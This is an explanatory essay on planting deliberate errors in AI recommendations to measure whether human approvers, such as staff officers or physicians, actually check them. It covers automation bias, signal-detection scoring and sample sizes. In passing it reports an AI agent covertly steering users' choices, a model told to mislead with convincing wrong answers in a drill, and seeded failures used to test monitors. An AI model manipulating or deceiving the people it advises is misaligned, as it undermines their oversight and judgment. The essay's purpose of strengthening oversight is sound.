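# Planting Errors in AI Recommendations to Test Whether Approvers Check Them

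## What a planted error is and what approval records cannot show

Organisations increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to recommend actions and require a person to approve them before they are carried out. This approval is meant to stop bad recommendations, but it works only if the person checks them. A planted error tests whether they do. A tester puts a known flaw into one recommendation without telling the person, then records whether they object.

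The idea is older than modern AI. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images to see how often the screeners spot them, and American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the examiners know. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite both as precedents in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They propose that AI companies plant flawed proposals among those AI agents submit for the most consequential decisions, such as approving a large training run, and report what share of the planted proposals the responsible people override. They write that nobody has yet run, or at least published, a comparable test on the people who review AI agents' work at those companies.

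### Four rejections in two hundred

Suppose an AI system at a military headquarters drafts supply and movement plans, such as fuel deliveries, convoy routes and truck allocations. A staff officer, who plans and coordinates on a commander's behalf, opens each draft, reads as much of it as they like, and approves or rejects it. At the end of the day, the log lists 200 drafts and 4 rejections.

A log with 4 rejections does not show whether the officer is checking the AI's plans. A diligent officer would leave this log if the AI made 4 errors and the officer caught them all. A careless officer would leave the same log if the AI made 20 errors and the officer caught only 4, sending 16 bad plans to the units. So would an officer who rejected 4 good plans to look busy or because they disliked a particular road.

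Let *p* be the share of drafts that contain an error, *h* the share of those that the officer catches, and *f* the share of sound drafts that the officer wrongly rejects. The share of drafts rejected is then *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*. The log gives only this total, 2 per cent, which is not enough to work out the three unknowns. Even if the officer never rejects a sound draft, 2 per cent of drafts could contain errors and the officer catch all of them, or 10 per cent could contain errors and the officer catch 20 per cent of them, or 40 per cent could contain errors and the officer catch 5 per cent of them.

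If a tester adds ten planted errors to the stream, the diligent officer catches about ten and the careless officer about two. The tester can calculate these catch rates without knowing how many errors the AI made on its own, because the tester knows how many were planted. Someone who catches one error in five would catch all ten about once in ten million tries. The catch rate also helps interpret the old log. If the officer catches a fifth of errors and rejected 4 drafts, all of them wrong, the AI probably made about 20 errors that day.

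Other entries in the log are of limited help. An officer who approves 200 drafts in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each, but the log can't show how much of that time went to reading. Overload doesn't show up as a backlog either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, describes reviewers who have more work than they can examine but keep approving at the usual rate, so the institution appears to function when seen from outside.

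Under UK law, a decision counts as fully automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a manager whose recruitment software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores but in practice glances at the reds and rejects them. Although a person clicked to reject each candidate, the ICO still classes these rejections as automated, because what counts is whether the person had real influence over the outcome and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most of the employers the ICO dealt with believed their managers were meaningfully involved, but they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying on the scores when applications piled up.

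A higher rejection rate would not show whether approvers check the recommendations either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports a study in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Although departing from the advice in the other 30 per cent of cases may look like independent judgment, the judges' error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of a control group. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says more generally that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading such figures alongside reviews of individual cases.

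Conversely, a record with no corrections can result from checking everything, and presumably also from checking nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, reports an experiment whose reviewer was a language model, so it bears on people only by analogy. When told nothing about the drafter's reliability, the reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing. When told that the drafter's error rate was 3 per cent, though it was really 30, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of the briefs. When told the true rate, it skipped no reviews and let no wrong figure through.

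### The terms

The *approver* is the person who must consent to an AI recommendation before it takes effect. A *planted error* is a flaw that a tester deliberately puts into a recommendation without the approver's knowledge. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of doing one's own checking. *Complacency* is watching an automated system less closely than the job requires, so that its failures go unnoticed.

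A *hit* is a flawed recommendation that the approver catches, and a *miss* is one that the approver lets through. A *false alarm* is a sound recommendation that the approver rejects or flags. *Prevalence* is the share of reviewed recommendations that are flawed.

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, and an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The officer makes the first kind by approving a convoy across a bridge too weak for it, and the second by failing to notice that a depot is nearly empty when no draft mentions the depot. A tester can plant either kind, by inserting a false statement or leaving out a warning.

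Complacency makes the approval log harder to interpret as the AI gets better. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research that found complacency more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. As an AI system improves, the rejection rate therefore falls both for a diligent officer, who has less to reject, and for a complacent one, who has stopped checking.

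The terms "hit" and "false alarm" come from signal detection theory, which distinguishes between a person's ability to tell flawed items from sound ones (sensitivity) and their readiness to object (the criterion). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. Counting hits alone is not enough, because an officer who rejects everything catches all ten planted errors but also stops the headquarters from acting on any sound recommendation. Testers therefore also include *sound controls*, which are unaltered, correct recommendations, and score how often the approver rejects them.

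Planting errors also raises the share of flawed drafts. On the diligent officer's day, 4 of 200 drafts were flawed, or 2 per cent. With the ten planted drafts added, 14 of 210 would be flawed, or nearly 7 per cent, and most of the errors would come from the tester.

### Overrides, audits, attacks and lessons

Overrides, cases where an approver goes against the AI, are easy to count, and many organisations will already have the data. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest tracking whether disagreement with the AI falls over time, since a fall may mean growing acquiescence. From the override count alone, however, it may equally mean that the AI improved. They also propose planted errors, which they call canaries, and make a stronger claim for them, describing a missed canary as "direct evidence of degraded judgement". Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues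 (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, also list the override rate and the detection rate for seeded errors as separate things to track.

An organisation could instead resolve the ambiguity by auditing the plans that the officer approved. If 16 of the 196 approved plans were bad, a careful review of 50 picked at random would find about four. But auditing takes a lot of skilled time, and the better the AI, the more sound plans an auditor must read to find a bad one. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule of thumb that arguing errors run below some rate takes about three divided by that rate in audits that find no errors, so some 3,000 for one in a thousand. Reid and colleagues would use both auditing and planting. For past cases, someone with ample time establishes the right answer, and the organisation compares it with what approvers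 catch under a normal load. For constructed cases, the tester knows the answer from the start, which is the main way planting saves work.

A planted error tests a person, and the tester can leave the AI system alone and edit only the draft that the approver sees. Some testers do instruct the system itself to err. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) describes a reliance drill, which deliberately worsens an AI system's advice to see whether its user notices. Other tests also insert faults, but to test software. Reid and colleagues describe one that feeds corrupted outputs, delayed responses and contradictory results into a group of AI agents and measures whether the group contains the fault or amplifies it. Apollo Research has seeded failures into records of AI agents' activity to find out what automated monitors miss.

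Classes that walk officers through bad AI plans may well make them better at spotting errors. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such classes, along with regular practice at the underlying task without AI. But unless someone also plants errors unannounced and counts how many the officers catch, the organisation learns only who attended.

### Measuring scrutiny and keeping people alert

Testers plant errors to measure how closely an approver checks on an ordinary day and to keep the approver alert. An approver who knows that any draft may contain a planted error has a reason to read every draft, even on days when the AI makes no errors of its own.

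Measuring approvers' usual checking and keeping them alert require different tests. A test for measurement should not change how approvers work, so the errors should be rare and unannounced, and telling approvers their score each time would distort the next result. A test for alertness is meant to change how they work, so the organisation announces the programme and tells approvers at once when they miss an error. Pistillo and colleagues want a measurement that companies could report to government. Mitchell and colleagues combine the two purposes, since they would have a missed canary trigger a break, a rotation to other work or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people start working to it.

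When planted errors are rare, the test takes longer. Hunter and colleagues suggest planting an error in perhaps one email in a thousand, in a hypothetical case where doctors approve AI-drafted emails to patients. At that rate, the staff officer, who has 200 drafts a day, would meet one planted error every five working days, and collecting the ten that separated the diligent officer from the careless one would take ten weeks. A unit that wants its officers to be alert this week would plant far more errors, but its results would then show how officers check when they are alert.

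### From a score to a judgment about the approver

Suppose the officer catches nine planted errors out of ten. The commander would like to conclude that the officer carefully checks recommendations before approving them, but that conclusion requires five premises.

1. *The planted error resembles real ones.* If the AI's real weakness is assuming that a road will stay open, and the tester plants swapped grid references, the score describes the officer's eye for swapped grid references.

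2. *A careful approver could catch it.* The officer needs the information, the time and the knowledge to see the flaw. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that came out of an academic seminar on human oversight, makes the effectiveness of oversight depend on how detectable the errors are as well as on the overseer's ability. Missing something that no one could have seen is no sign of carelessness.

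3. *Enough were planted.* An officer who catches one error in five will catch two out of two about one time in 25. With a few hundred officers under test, some careless ones will pass on luck.

4. *The test did not change the behaviour it measures.* Pistillo and colleagues concede that tests of this kind plausibly overstate real detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

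5. *Catching errors is a sign of real judgment.* An officer may find every wrong fuel figure and never ask whether the convoy should go at all. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86 per cent of the time, the option that their AI agent had covert instructions to favour. The figure would mean more beside the share who pick that option with no agent steering them, but it points to a gap in the method. An AI system can steer a person between two defensible options without making any error for the person to catch.

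The nine out of ten that the commander was hoping for needs all five, but a bad score needs less support. If the officer misses eight plain errors out of ten, any suspicion of a test should have raised the score, and it is clear without settling what judgment is that the officer didn't read the drafts or only half read them. Someone still has to show that the errors could be caught, which an officer with a poor score will probably dispute.

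## Choosing errors that a careful approver would catch

An officer who misses eight out of ten planted errors is likely to say that nobody could have found them, so the tester needs an answer ready before the test begins. Hunter and colleagues provide one by defining over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. Suppose a draft sends fuel trucks over a bridge too weak to carry them. An officer who approves it is over-reliant if they would have picked another road when planning unaided, but not if they had no way to learn the bridge's limit.

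A more common measure counts the wrong advice that people accept, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses the term in that sense. By that count both officers fail. Hunter's definition is fairer to the individual, but the organisation should worry about both officers. If nobody can learn the bridge's limit from the papers that come with the draft, requiring approval does nothing to protect the convoy. The tester should treat that as a finding about the procedure and leave it out of the officer's score.

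The drill doesn't record what the person would have done alone, so the tester has to assume it. Researchers can measure it by asking for an unaided answer first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 per cent, then judged again after seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. The study reports those 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong.

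### How a reliance drill runs

Hunter and colleagues describe two ways to plant errors in AI advice. A tester can edit the advice by hand, as when a senior doctor alters one detail of a diagnosis before a student sees it, or instruct the model to err. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, an exam question about a breathless woman with an unusual heart sound and told it to mislead the user with a short, convincing explanation. It answered aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Without the instruction, it typically gave the right answer, a hole between two chambers of the heart.

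Instructing the model to make the errors is quicker when the tester needs hundreds of them, but the tester gives up control over how hard each one is to spot. The model may produce something absurd, or an error argued so well that a specialist would accept it. If someone will dispute the test's result, hand editing seems better, because the tester knows exactly where the flaw is and which document exposes it.

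Choosing the error is the first of five steps, followed by assessing the risk, running the drill, looking for harm, and correcting the people who failed. The choice depends on what the organisation wants from the task. If people with enough time would make no errors, and even a small error would ruin the result, a small error is enough. If speed also matters, someone has to judge how bad a quick answer must be before a person working slowly alone would do better. A fuel plan that takes a minute to produce and is 300 litres out in 220,000 is probably still better than the one the officer would finish by evening. Under Hunter's definition, approving that plan isn't over-reliance, so the error isn't worth planting. When nobody can name the threshold in advance, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting errors that range from mild to glaring, and treating a missed glaring error as a stronger sign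 of over-reliance.

The tester has to balance realism against safety. Unannounced drills during normal work show the most about how people behave, but the tester must be able to stop them before anyone is hurt. Hunter and colleagues would test military and nuclear systems only in training environments. In a hospital, a manager could secretly time the drill to avoid emergencies, and Hunter and colleagues would have the email system block outgoing messages during the drill. Afterwards, the tester checks that nobody acted on the bad advice. The tester also watches for staff who become anxious, stop trusting good advice, or turn to AI tools that nobody monitors. People who fail get a warning, then a course if they keep failing. If many people fail, the organisation might add safeguards or, in the extreme case, take the AI away.

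### The trial they proposed, and the nearest ones since

Hunter and colleagues presented the drill in 2024 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They sketch an experiment but do not report running one. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard multiple-choice questions in an hour, or about one a minute. One group would work without AI. A second would see AI advice on every question. A third would see the same advice, except that it would be deliberately wrong on one or two unscored questions, and the students would learn immediately how they had done.

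To measure over-reliance, the researchers would count the questions that more students got right without AI than with it. If the count is lower in the drilled group than in the group with ordinary advice, the drill has helped. If the drilled group also scores worse overall, its students have probably become so suspicious that they reject good advice.

This trial would test whether a drill with feedback reduces over-reliance, but not whether the drill identifies the people who over-rely on the AI. The second question matters more to an organisation that wants to score its approvers, and one or two wrong suggestions are too few to judge any one student well. Researchers could partly answer that question with the same data by checking whether the students who failed the drill also lost the most marks to the AI's ordinary mistakes.

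Nobody seems to have published a test of this design. The closest study is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, and each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes with recommendations from ChatGPT available. Half of them received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group given errors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the other group, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

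So planted errors do mislead trained doctors, but the trial can't establish over-reliance in Hunter's sense, because no group worked without AI. In three cases, the physicians with flawed advice received wrong answers while the others received right ones. Their scores could have been lower because the wrong answers misled them or because they lacked the right ones. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and about 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some physicians may have avoided the errors by never seeing them.

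A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a traffic-light rating that combined the judgments of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings didn't teach any medicine, so some of the physicians without them presumably knew enough to catch the errors but didn't use what they knew. A red light may also have led physicians to drop the advice without finding the flaw.

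### What careful people miss

Even a careful approver is unlikely to catch every planted error. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a review of research on human error, reports that individual inspectors find 50 to 60 per cent of the errors seeded in spreadsheets. Proofreaders catch 85 to 95 per cent of misspellings that aren't words, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70 per cent of those that form another word. The people in these studies looked at every word or every formula.

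Detection rates vary widely from one error to another. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports an average of 60 per cent across nine experiments with over 1,000 participants. But of 14 errors of varying complexity, three had rates below 10 per cent and half had rates below 40. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports rates near 90 per cent only for typing and pointing mistakes in short formulas. A tester can therefore get almost any score by choosing which errors to plant. Nearly everyone who looks will catch a mistyped number, but most careful people will miss a flaw in the logic of a long calculation.

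The tester can first try the planted drafts on experienced colleagues. The tester gives a few of them a draft each, tells them it contains one flaw, and lets them review it with no queue waiting, noting who finds the flaw and how long it takes. If none of them can find it, the tester leaves it out of the scoring. A few other colleagues then review the same drafts without any warning, in the time the officer normally has, and the tester judges the officer against their detection rate.

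Planted errors can be about as hard to catch as real ones. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people found 54 of 97 errors that others had made naturally (56 per cent), which is close to the rate for seeded errors. It is an open question whether the rates would also be close for a language model's mistakes.

### Seven flaws and the checks that find them

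The table lists flaws that a tester could plant in a supply plan, with the check that would expose each.

| Flaw | Example | What the approver must do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The plan gives a depot 90,000 litres; the stock report gives 60,000 | Open the cited source |
| Stale data | The figure matches last week's stock report, but this week's is out | Look for a newer source |
| Arithmetic slip | The truckloads don't add up to the stated total | Redo the sum |
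| Broken constraint | A driver has a 14-hour shift where the rule allows 10 | Know the rule and apply it |
| Missing option | The plan never considers rail | Think about the task apart from the draft |
| Wrong objective | The plan saves fuel when the commander asked for speed | Reread the order |
| Overstated confidence | "The road will stay open", from a forecast that gives it a 60 per cent chance | Compare the claim with its evidence |

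Wrong facts and stale data can look alike but require different checks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. A wrong fact with a real citation tests whether an officer opens the source or is satisfied that one is cited. Opening the source won't expose stale data, because the number there matches the one in the recommendation.

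Planting mostly arithmetic slips and swapped digits may give approvers practice on the wrong errors. Testers will be tempted to use them because they take seconds to write and the right answer is indisputable. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* gives the mix of errors that people made in two studies of spreadsheet building. Mechanical errors, such as typing mistakes or pointing to the wrong cell, were 23 per cent of the total in one study and 3 per cent in the other. Logic errors made up about 45 per cent in both, and omissions 31 and 53 per cent. An AI system will have its own mix, which the tester can estimate from mistakes already found.

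Approvers may lack the knowledge needed to spot some flaws. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find the flaws in eight AI-written analyses of sales data. Participants found no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some of the serious ones, even though a note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and the best three performers would earn a bonus. Virk and Liu labelled each flaw by whether spotting it took technical knowledge, marketing knowledge or neither, and found that lack of knowledge didn't explain every miss. When the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without mentioning holidays, most participants missed the omission, though holidays are a familiar topic in marketing. Similar labels would help a tester choose flaws that a particular approver could fairly be expected to catch. A logistics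 officer ought to question a wrong truckload figure, but perhaps not the statistics behind a demand forecast.

The approver must also have access to whatever exposes the flaw. Virk and Liu's participants couldn't see the AI's code, so the study left out flaws that showed only there. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes an experiment in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never completed a full task, because the bugs were in the code and its internal state, and people couldn't trace them from the output.

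Objecting should also be as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a written justification, some officers will notice a planted error but approve it anyway, and the tester will record a miss.

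### One comparison, three flaws

Suppose a brigade needs 220,000 litres of fuel by 06:00 on Thursday. The order from its division, the headquarters above it, also requires 80,000 of those litres by 18:00 on Wednesday so that the lead battalion can move. The AI compares three courses of action, the plans a staff prepares for its commander to choose from.

| Course of action | Load | First 80,000 litres arrive | Last litres arrive | Problem |
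|---|---|---|---|---|
| North road | 24 trucks with 10,000 litres each | Wednesday 15:00 | Thursday 02:00 | Slowest to finish |
| South road | 24 trucks with 10,000 litres each | Wednesday 13:00 | Wednesday 23:00 | A bridge with a 15-tonne limit; loaded trucks weigh 22 |
| Rail | One train with 240,000 litres | Wednesday 22:00 | Wednesday 22:00 | Too late for the lead battalion |

The sound draft recommends the north road. The tester makes three altered copies, each with one flaw, and gives them to different officers, because an officer who finds a flaw will stop reading and send the draft back.

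The easiest flaw is an arithmetic error. The copy gives the north road's total as 200,000 litres, which is not enough, so it recommends the train despite the delay. The officer can catch the error from the page alone by multiplying 24 by 10,000, which takes a few seconds.

A harder copy contains stale data. It gives the bridge's limit as 40 tonnes, cites Monday's engineering report, and recommends the south road, but the engineers lowered the limit to 15 tonnes on Tuesday. To catch the error, the officer has to open the engineers' folder, notice the later report, and compare the new limit with the weight of a truck, which might take four minutes. An officer who opens only the cited report will find 40 tonnes there and miss the error.

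The hardest copy to catch has the wrong objective. It ranks the courses by when the last litres arrive, leaves out the column of first arrivals, and recommends the train. Every number in it is correct. To see the problem, the officer must open the division's order, find the Wednesday deadline, and check the movement schedule for what each course delivers by then. With a long order, that could take ten minutes or more.

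These times are guesses until the tester measures them by trying the copies on colleagues, but they already show what a fair test can demand. The staff officer has 2.4 minutes per draft, enough to catch the error in the sum and not much else. Clinicians in simulations took 4.5 minutes on average to edit an AI-drafted note, according to *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations. At that pace, 200 drafts would take 15 hours. At ten minutes each, the officer would finish 48 in a day. If an officer with 200 drafts a day misses the error in the train, the tester has learned that the workload leaves too little time for that check. Only a test with a lighter queue would show whether the officer would also skip the order with all afternoon free. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites evidence that people defer to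 an algorithm more as its output gets harder to verify, so workload and deference probably both add to misses on the hardest copy.

### The option that isn't on the list

An officer might catch the errors in the sum, the bridge and the deadline and still let the AI decide which plans are worth comparing. The tester can check for this by deleting the north road from a fourth copy of the draft. That copy compares a road with a weak bridge against a late train, and recommends the train. Its facts are all correct and its objective is the division's own. To catch the error, the officer has to look at a map and ask why the draft leaves out the north road.

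People, including experts, are bad at noticing what has been left out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people diagrams that sorted the reasons why a car fails to start into branches, such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, with a last branch for all other problems. When a diagram lacked major branches, people should have put far more of the failures under "all other problems", but they were quite insensitive to what was missing. This was true of experienced garage mechanics as well as college students. In Virk and Liu's survey, too, nobody named the variables that the AI should have added to its sales data.

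Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of causes that aren't shown (availability), they may file the missing causes under the remaining branches because the labels are vague (ambiguity), or they may assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important (credibility). An approver who misses the north road because they assume the AI included everything important is trusting it too much. One who didn't think of the road might have missed it in a colleague's plan too, but would get the same score.

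Missing a planted omission is weak evidence that an officer didn't check carefully, since careful and knowledgeable people often miss omissions. Catching one is much stronger evidence that the officer did, because reading the draft closely isn't enough to find it. With arithmetic slips, a miss is more informative than a catch.

The omission test also needs a missing option that clearly should have been included. The north road qualifies because it is the only plan that works. In many decisions several options are defensible, and the AI can steer the choice without omitting anything clearly essential. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested such decisions by giving 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asking how to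 manage each patient's fluids and blood pressure. Some physicians saw a list of two or three treatments to consider. They chose a listed treatment 38.5 per cent of the time, while unaided physicians chose the same treatments 15.6 per cent of the time. The effect was about as strong for poor lists as for good ones.

The list did not make the physicians' decisions measurably worse. With it, they chose an optimal treatment 47.9 per cent of the time, compared with 47.1 per cent for unaided physicians. A tester who counted only bad decisions would have concluded that the list had no influence, although it had changed many of their choices.

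When physicians saw a single recommendation and it was poor, many chose a treatment one step away from it, and those neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than ones further off. An approve-or-reject record would miss this behaviour. The difference between these physicians and unaided ones in how often they did this was not statistically significant. Still, a staff officer may well do the same, moving a convoy to a better road without reporting a flaw, and the tester should count that change as catching the error.

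Sivaraman and colleagues could measure all this because five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance, including those the AI didn't list, and because each physician decided one case without AI. A headquarters could likewise have experienced planners rate the possible courses of action before the exercise and have officers plan some tasks without AI. It could also have officers write down their own options before they open the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. But if officers do this only during the test, they will look more independent than they are.

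Having the AI list more alternatives takes less effort but is less dependable. Virk and Liu gave a second group two alternatives at each step of the analysis, and that group found more flaws on four of the eight tasks. In one task, the AI had tested only one price from a range. Four of the nine participants who saw the alternatives noticed this, compared with eight of the nine who saw the same steps without them.

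The most direct way to test whether an AI steers approvers between defensible options is to vary the list of options at random. Half the officers receive a comparison of the north road, the south road (with a sound bridge this time) and a barge, and the other half receive the same facts with a train in place of the barge. If the shares choosing the two roads differ a great deal between the halves, or if a plan gains support from being listed first, the AI's presentation is influencing some of the choices. All four plans would work, so no single officer's answer is wrong and the result describes only the group as a whole.

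## What a detection score means and how many trials it needs

An officer who catches nine of ten planted errors may be rejecting nearly every draft, or may have been lucky. Someone who normally catches two-thirds of errors would catch at least nine of ten about 10% of the time.

### Telling good drafts from bad ones

Reviewer A rejects 90 per cent of the planted errors and 40 per cent of the sound controls, while Reviewer B rejects 70 per cent and 5 per cent. A scores higher if the tester counts only catches. But in a headquarters with 200 drafts a day, 4 of them flawed, A would catch an average of 3.6 flawed drafts a day and send back about 78 sound ones, while B would catch 2.8 and send back about 10.

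A's extra catches could come from seeing flaws better or from rejecting more drafts. To separate the two, signal detection theory assumes that every draft gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Flawed drafts look worse on average, but some look fine, and some good drafts look odd. The reviewer rejects any draft that looks worse than a threshold. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve, and the two curves are equally wide, the tester can use the rejection rates for flawed and good drafts to work out how far apart the curves are and where the threshold sits.

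The calculation uses a function called z, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The position is measured in standard deviations from the middle, and z(*p*) is the point that has a share *p* of the curve below it. So z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64. Spreadsheets have the function built in. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas:

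d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The first formula adds two distances. A rejects 90 per cent of flawed drafts, so A's threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations below the middle of the flawed curve. A rejects 40 per cent of sound drafts, so the threshold lies 0.25 standard deviations above the middle of the sound curve. The distance between the two middles is therefore 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.5 standard deviations. The second formula gives the distance from the threshold to the point halfway between the two middles.

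| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 40% | 5% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Criterion, c | −0.5 | +0.6 |

A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell flawed drafts from sound ones. A negative c means that the reviewer rejects drafts readily, and a positive c means that they reject reluctantly. B catches fewer errors than A but is better at telling flawed drafts from sound ones. If B rejected as readily as A, sending back 40 per cent of sound drafts, B would catch about 97 per cent of the errors. If A rejected only 5 per cent of sound drafts, A would catch about 46 per cent of the errors.

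The commander should therefore tell B to object on weaker suspicion, and give A training, more time or better sources. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar case from industry. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because they become more reluctant to call an item faulty, so remedies meant to restore their ability to see faults would fail.

Whether the commander would rather have A or B on duty today depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A catches 0.8 more bad plans a day than B and sends back 69 more good ones, so A is the better choice only if letting a bad plan through does at least 86 times as much harm as sending back a good one. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on people who watch for rare signals, gives the general rule that the ideal threshold rises with the number of sound items for each flawed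 one and falls as misses become more harmful relative to false alarms. With 49 sound drafts for every flawed one, and counting only the harm from mistakes, an officer should have a c of 0 only if a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm.

Counting only catches can hide a large change in how someone reviews. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some correct and some with planted errors. Some recommendations came with a long account of how carefully the AI had checked its work. The models caught 99 to 100 per cent of the planted errors with or without this account. But they wrongly rejected 39 per cent of the correct recommendations without it and 60 per cent with the most detailed versions, and c fell from −0.9 to −1.6 while d′ did not fall. These reviewers were language models, but a tester who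 planted only errors would miss the same change in a human officer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related argument that people who use AI advice can stay equally accurate while the amount of evidence they require shifts.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether each catch named the criterion the restaurant failed to meet, and 98 per cent did. A tester should likewise count an officer's rejection as a catch only if the officer names the planted error. An officer who rejects the south-road plan because they dislike the road hasn't caught the weak bridge.

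In live work, the tester doesn't have to prepare sound controls, because most drafts are already sound. A colleague can recheck the few drafts the officer rejected and count how many were fine. If the officer rejects 10 of 200 drafts in a day and 8 of those were fine, the false alarm rate is about 4 per cent. In a short exercise with a few dozen drafts, one false alarm moves the rate by several points, so the tester needs more sound controls and has to verify them in advance.

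Papers differ on the sign of c. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of how people combine their judgment with an AI's, a negative c means a tendency to accept the advice, while here it means a tendency to reject. The assumption that both curves are equally wide may be wrong, in which case d′ changes with the threshold even when the reviewer's ability doesn't. The tester can't check this assumption with approve-or-reject answers, but can if officers instead rate each draft from 1 (certainly sound) to 6 (certainly flawed), by calculating hits and false alarms at each of the five cut-offs.

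A more basic objection, which Gawron credits to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, is that evidence may not lie on a single scale. Spotting a wrong sum is different from spotting a missing deadline, and an officer could be good at one and bad at the other. A single d′ for a mixed set of flaws averages over these differences, so the tester should also report the hit rate for each kind of flaw.

### What ten trials can show

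The commander wants to know what share of errors an officer catches in general, and a score of 6 out of 10 planted errors gives only a rough estimate. An officer who catches 26 per cent of errors in the long run would catch six or more out of ten only one time in 40, and an officer who catches 88 per cent would catch six or fewer equally rarely. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore 26 to 88 per cent, so the officer may miss most errors or only about one in eight.

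A perfect score leaves less doubt, but still a fair amount. An officer who catches 74 per cent of errors would catch ten in a row 5 per cent of the time, so after 10 out of 10 the tester can say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the officer misses no more than 26 per cent. With 30 trials, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 10 per cent if the officer catches every error and about 15 per cent if the officer misses one.

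| Errors planted | 95% interval if the officer catches 60% | Highest plausible miss rate if the officer catches all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% to 88% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% to 81% | 14% |
| 50 | 45% to 74% | 6% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 3% |
| 200 | 53% to 67% | 1.5% |

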